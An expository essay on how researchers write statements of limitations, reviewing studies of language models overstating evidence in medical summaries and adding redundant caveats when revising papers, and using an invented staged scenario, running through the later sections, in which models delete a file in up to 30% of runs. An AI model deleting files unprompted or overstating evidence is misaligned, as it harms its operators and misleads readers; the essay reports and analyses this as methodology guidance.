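Peters and Chin-Yee collected their summaries in 2024 and March 2025, so their percentages do not describe the models people use now. They reported that newer models tended to do worse, but the trend was uneven. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4.5 added 21 generalised texts on the medical abstracts, fewer than the older GPT-4 Turbo. These results are not a reliable guide to how a model released in 2026 would perform.

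The later studies of summaries are smaller or measure different things. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The models had instructions to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data. Unsupported claims were still the most serious problem, with an average score of 1.55, where 1 means a clear violation and 3 means none. But one person assigned the scores, using only 51 pairs of trial records and summaries, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only one of the three models from 2026.

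*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports a more favourable result. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 summarised a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation in November 2025, and the study found no significant difference from human experts. That doesn't prove the summaries were equally good. The models also had fewer opportunities to overstate a single result, because a consensus document has already turned many studies into recommendations.

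A model can also mention a limitation and still give an answer that disregards it. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, researchers asked GPT-5 whether an operation improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. It answered "yes" instead of "no evidence", even though its response acknowledged that there were no randomised trials. The researchers write that GPT-5 often overstated the strength of evidence. This was a question-answering test, but the error resembles that of the medical authors who listed limitations without tempering their conclusions.

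In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate research conclusions worded as generics, in the past tense or with hedges. Laypeople rated the generics as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. Peters and colleagues caution that such ratings do not reveal beliefs. The ratings might help explain why models use generics in summaries, but the experiment did not involve any summarising.

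### When AI adds caveats

Some of the newest models instead add unsupported caveats when people ask them to revise a paper. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked for versions that would hold up under peer review. They then counted qualifications that the original paragraph did not support. In paragraphs that analysed results, the originals had 0.04 per 100 words, Claude Opus 5.5's versions had 0.08, and those by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 1.30. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9% of the original claims, while the other models almost never retracted any.

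The request strongly affected how many unsupported qualifications the models added. When Liao and colleagues asked them only to polish the text, none added any. When they asked GPT-6 Astra for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning reviewers, it added about 80% as many as when they mentioned peer review. Asking for accuracy therefore made these revisions more cautious, whereas it had made the earlier summaries broader. The models and the tasks both differed, so the contrast does not show that newer models write more cautious summaries.

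Two doctoral students compared a sample of the changes with the full papers. Both considered 18 of the changes to be retractions, and they agreed that 13 of these were justified. None of the 18 retracted a claim that both students thought the paper fully supported. The added qualifications were less useful. Of the 60 they checked, both students called 36 redundant, 16 justified and 3 wrong.

AI reviewers nevertheless rewarded these additions. When another model deleted only the unsupported qualifications, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 on a scale of 1 to 10, though the deletions may also have removed some useful content. Four human readers rated paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra had either polished or revised to address reviewers' concerns, with each reader seeing only one version of any paragraph. They rated the revised versions as harder to read and their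 writers as less certain. Researchers who use one model to revise a paper and another to review it could therefore end up with more caveats that add no new information.

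## What makes a statement of limits useful, and when does it mislead?

The students who checked GPT-6 Astra's extra qualifications called most of them redundant and very few wrong. A caveat can be true without helping readers use a result. Researchers in machine learning, medical education and psychology have suggested ways to write more useful caveats.

### Finding the limitations

REAL ML is a set of instructions and a worksheet that machine learning researchers can use to look for limitations when writing up a study. To develop it, Smith and colleagues first interviewed 20 machine learning researchers, who each tried a draft on one of their own papers. Six researchers with expertise in neighbouring fields such as psychology then reviewed it, and four more tried a near-final version on papers they were about to submit. Participants who started from a list of common types of limitation stuck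 too closely to the examples, so the tool now starts with the sources of limitations: constraints researchers could not avoid, problems they did not foresee and decisions they made.

The authors then work through three steps, which take at least an hour and a half in total.

1. **Recognise.** They list every limitation they can think of, with its source and type. The types include fidelity (how well the study matches the real problem) and robustness (whether small changes would alter the result).
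2. **Explore.** They spend about ten minutes on each limitation, noting what they could have done instead and what different readers need to know about it.
3. **Articulate.** They turn the notes into a draft. If space is short, they concentrate on the limitations that most affect the findings.

One sample entry in the worksheet concerns a study that paid online workers to label comments as toxic. It explains that the paper's claims apply only to what those workers consider toxic, which is more specific than just calling the labels subjective.

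All four researchers in the last stage said the tool made them feel better prepared to write about the limitations of their work. They worked at the same institutions as the tool's developers or collaborated with people there, so their answers are weak evidence that the tool would help others.

A worksheet also can't remove authors' reasons for not disclosing limitations. Over half of the participants brought up the fear that disclosure would make a paper more likely to be rejected. One participant usually included only three or four limitations per paper, partly to avoid admitting too many to reviewers. Another left out limitations that could harm society because other machine learning papers did not mention them. A third said that authors want to overemphasise how general their results are because reviewers value generality. Smith and colleagues suspect that their volunteers were more open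 about limitations than most researchers, so the interviews may understate the stigma.

### Confession, dismissal and reflection

Fear of reviewers also affects how authors word the limitations they do admit. Smith and colleagues take three labels for the ways authors do this from Lorelei Lingard and Christopher Watling's guide for health researchers. Lingard had already described the same three approaches in *The art of limitations* (2015).

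In the confessional, authors ask readers to forgive a flaw: "We tested only one model because our budget was limited." Lingard thinks they hope for credit for noticing the flaw before the reviewers do. In the dismissal, authors admit a flaw and immediately play it down: "We tested only one model, but we are confident that it is typical." They have probably learned that reviewers use limitations as reasons to reject papers. In the reflection, authors explain how the flaw affects the conclusion: "Our model could delete the file but had no way to object to the plan, so deletions may be more common here than in an office where the model could object."

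Lingard recommends only the reflection, though she concedes that it takes more space and may expose authors to reviewers who are looking for faults. She does not report how often authors use each approach. A dismissal can also be reasonable if the authors have evidence for it, as in "We tested only one model, but two others behaved similarly in a pilot study." The earlier version is a problem because the authors give no reason for their confidence.

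### Saying where a finding should hold

A statement of limits can also begin with the cases a finding does cover. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay propose that psychology researchers describe the people, materials, procedures and historical circumstances to which they expect a result to apply, and support this with evidence or theory. In the invented office study, the equivalents would be the models, emails, software and test date. "We expect this from any model that can read email and delete files" is a bold claim, but other teams could test it and prove it wrong.

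The three psychologists also drafted statements for their own past papers. In one experiment, students came to falsely remember a childhood prank in which they and another child put slime in a teacher's desk. In the new statement, the psychologists predict that showing people a photograph would also produce more false memories of similar events, if the photograph helps them imagine the event. They warn readers not to use the study's rate to predict how often people falsely remember childhood sexual abuse. They also suggest that the other child's part in the story may have made the photograph more effective. Readers therefore learn where the finding should apply, which use to avoid and whether one feature may have raised or lowered the result.

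*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) discusses limitations as part of a broader complaint that AI researchers usually equate rigour with applying methods correctly. It argues that rigour also depends on a study's background knowledge, the values that influence it, how its concepts are defined, how its findings are reported and what its authors infer from them. Limitations bear most directly on inferences. Authors who don't recognise a limitation may claim too much, and if they recognise it but don't disclose it, readers may misuse the claim.

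Olteanu and colleagues give the example of an AI system that scores high on a test of mathematical reasoning. Someone could conclude that it answers textbook questions on linear algebra accurately, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second conclusion requires a definition of expert reasoning and evidence that the test measures it, and more questions of the same kind would supply neither. Authors can find their most important limitations by listing each assumption they need to get from the score to the claim.

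### Rewriting a boilerplate sentence

"Our findings may not generalise to larger models" could appear in almost any paper on language models, since most teams could name a larger model they did not test. Readers can't tell from it which finding is in doubt or why.

Suppose the invented team also runs its scenario on two smaller versions of the same model. The three versions have 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they delete the file in 14, 21 and 30 of 100 runs respectively. The team could then rewrite the sentence in four steps.

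1. **Name the claim.** "Our 30% deletion rate may not hold for larger models." The word "findings" could also have meant that deletions occur at all, which no result from a larger model could overturn.
2. **Give the reason.** "We tested nothing above 32 billion parameters, and the rate rose with size among the models we tested."
3. **Give the likely direction and size of the error.** "Each fourfold increase in size added about 8 percentage points, so 30% is probably too low for a model with 128 billion parameters. If the trend continues, the rate would be about 38%."
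4. **Name the test that would settle it.** "Running the same scenario on a model of that size would show whether the rate keeps rising."

The third step is the most speculative. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 2 to 14 points, and three models are too few to show whether the trend is a straight line. If the team had tested only one size, it would have no trend to extend and should say it doesn't know the direction of the error. The REAL ML worksheet has a question about how a limitation affects the claims, but none specifically about direction or size.

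Thinking about the fourth step also shows how large the test must be. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂, the team needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each model. For 30% and 38% this is about 730, so another 100 runs would probably not settle the question.

The team can then put the restriction in the main claim: "In one staged scenario, three versions of a model with 2 to 32 billion parameters deleted the file in 14% to 30% of runs, and larger versions did so more often." Anyone who quotes this sentence also quotes its limits. In the medical trial, by contrast, a separate limitations section had no clear effect on the clinicians. The team can use the limitations section mainly to discuss larger models and how to test them.

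### Caveats that serve as cover

Suppose a team calls its paper "Language Models Sabotage Their Operators" and admits on page nine that it tested one family of models in one scenario. Most people will repeat the title. The caveat gives the team an answer to critics, but it doesn't correct the impression that made the paper popular.

Authors can also leave out a caveat until they need it. *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, a post on a statistics blog, complains that researchers make very general claims from very specific experiments, then "suddenly remember all the conditions on generality" when someone fails to replicate their study.

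In the authors' defence, nobody can list every condition in advance, and a failed replication may be how they discover that one matters. SPSP's *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* advise psychologists to allow for constraints that later studies may find. This defence is convincing if someone tests the new condition, for example by running the office scenario with both the old and the new wording of the email. Pointing out a difference is not enough, because any two experiments differ in some way. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) adds that people interpret such differences flexibly, so they often can't settle afterwards whether a replication was close enough to the original. Stating the limits beforehand leaves less room for this disagreement.

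A sweeping title can mislead non-specialists, even if titles have to be short and specialists know how to read them. Authors can check a title by reading the main caveat immediately after it. In "Language models sabotage their operators, but we tested only one family in one staged scenario", the mismatch is obvious, and changing the title would fix it.

### Too many caveats to be useful

A paper can also mislead by listing twenty limitations as if they were equally serious. Suppose the invented team's scoring software counted two moved files as deleted, and correcting this changes the rate from 30% to 28%. The team also doesn't know how often real conversations resemble its scenario, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 3 in 1,000 to 3 in 10 million across the cases considered earlier. If the team gives each problem one sentence, readers who want to know about everyday use can't tell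 that the second matters far more.

Several participants in the REAL ML study struggled to decide how many limitations to report and how to prioritize them. One said that reviewers could reject a paper for mentioning too few or too many. Advisers had told two junior researchers that they listed too many. Another participant, who had worked on research ethics, said that machine learning researchers kept asking for a "Richter scale" of severity so that they would know which limitations to discuss first.

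There is still a good argument for a long list. A limitation that most readers can ignore may be essential to someone repeating the study, and authors who choose what to leave out may leave out whatever embarrasses them. Authors can meet both needs by ranking the limitations. Next to the main result, they can explain the few that could change the conclusion, and they can put the rest in an appendix. Smith and colleagues suggest that the appendix could also include the completed worksheet.

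Simons, Shoda and Lindsay recommend another way to keep the list short, which is to end with a stock sentence stating that the authors have no reason to believe the results depend on anything else about the participants, materials or context. The sentence could appear in almost any paper, but readers still learn from it that the authors expect the result to survive changes they did not mention.

### Underclaiming

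Authors who worry about hype may overstate what AI systems can't do. Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that NLP researchers often do this, and gives several examples.

In 2017 Jia and Liang altered the passages in SQuAD, a reading test for AI systems, in ways that fooled many systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the harder altered version. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69. Its error on the altered version was about half as large, although the alterations still lowered its score by 20 points. Later papers nevertheless cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

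Slow research makes this mistake easier to make. Bowman looked at ten papers analysing language models, chosen at random from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a model from 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of common-sense reasoning, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. These models are now obsolete, but research still lags behind new models. The main study of AI summaries, for example, used models from 2025 or earlier.

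Some tests also make failure certain. Researchers build an adversarial test set by collecting questions that a particular model gets wrong. A model that answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly would score zero on a set made up entirely of its mistakes. Since people disagree about the right answers to some questions, researchers could build a set on which a careful person would score zero. Bowman found papers that cited results from such tests as evidence of general weaknesses, without mentioning how the researchers had chosen the questions.

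Bowman argues that understating what AI systems can do causes harm even when the motive is caution. Suppose a company finds that a language model works well for screening job applications. If researchers tell the company that the model doesn't understand language, the company may stop listening before it hears a true warning about racial bias. Understatement also leaves people less prepared for the effects of better systems. Bowman supports this with reasoning and examples, but does not measure how often companies or governments react this way.

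Whether underclaiming is safer than overclaiming depends on the decision a reader faces. Hype encourages people to deploy systems that don't work, and Bowman acknowledges that it is a serious problem, probably worst in company publicity and the media. Overstating a model's ability is more dangerous when a company is considering whether to let it diagnose patients. But if a government is considering whether a model could help criminals break into computers, the greater danger is understating its ability. An author can't know which decision a reader will face, so accuracy is a better policy than deliberate pessimism.

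Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much less capable than the best available, and whether the researchers designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. He doesn't ask for the same details about successes, because a new generation of models is likely to repeat the successes of the last one but not its failures.

### Does a denial need evidence?

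Bowman wants researchers to hold negative claims to the same standards of evidence as positive ones, even when the negative claims sound modest. For statements of limits, this raises the question of what evidence an author needs before writing that a result does not show something.

Whether a statement of limits is useful or misleading depends on exactly what the author denies. To say that a result doesn't establish a conclusion, the author only has to describe a realistic case in which the result is correct and the conclusion is false. The study's own methods often provide enough information to do this. The author needs evidence against the conclusion to say that it is false. Bowman's examples show how easily people move from the first claim to the second.

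| Example | What the evidence supports | A broader claim | What the broader claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered SQuAD passages | High scores on the original test did not show that systems from 2017 could cope with altered passages | Current systems fail in the same way | Tests of current systems |
| Analyses of BERT | BERT failed one test of common-sense reasoning | Language models can't do this kind of reasoning | Tests of newer and better models |
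| Adversarial test sets | A zero on selected questions does not show how often a model fails in general | Language models ignore words such as "not" | Questions chosen without regard to whether a model fails them |
| An argument by Bender and Koller about meaning | Good performance on text does not show that a model has learned meaning, if meaning links language to the outside world | Models succeed only by exploiting biased patterns | Experiments on how models solve the tasks |

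Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. This is a harder case because the claim depends on how meaning is defined. Bowman finds it convincing under some common definitions but not all. Bender and Koller therefore have to defend their definition, but they don't need an experiment. Their argument also doesn't predict how well a model will translate a document, so a good translation would not refute it.

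Authors can also go wrong by saying that a result has no bearing on a conclusion. This is true only if the result is equally likely whether the conclusion is true or false. Suppose the invented team thinks it had a 60% chance of seeing roughly 30 deletions if most other companies' models would also delete the file, and a 20% chance if most would not. If the team initially put the probability that most would delete it at 50%, the result should raise that to 75%. The team can truthfully write that its study does not establish how other models behave, but "our study tells us nothing about other models" would be an underclaim.

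"May not generalise" could mean that nobody has tested larger models or that the author expects them to behave differently, and the phrase is popular partly because of this ambiguity. Smith and colleagues advise authors who are unsure of a limitation's effect to report what they know first and then label any speculation as such. This partly addresses the participant's worry that speculative warnings turn into myths, since readers can see which warnings have evidence behind them. Critics of a study should do the same. They can say without proof that they suspect the 30 deletions are an artefact of the staged office, but to assert it they would have to change the staging and show that the deletions stop.
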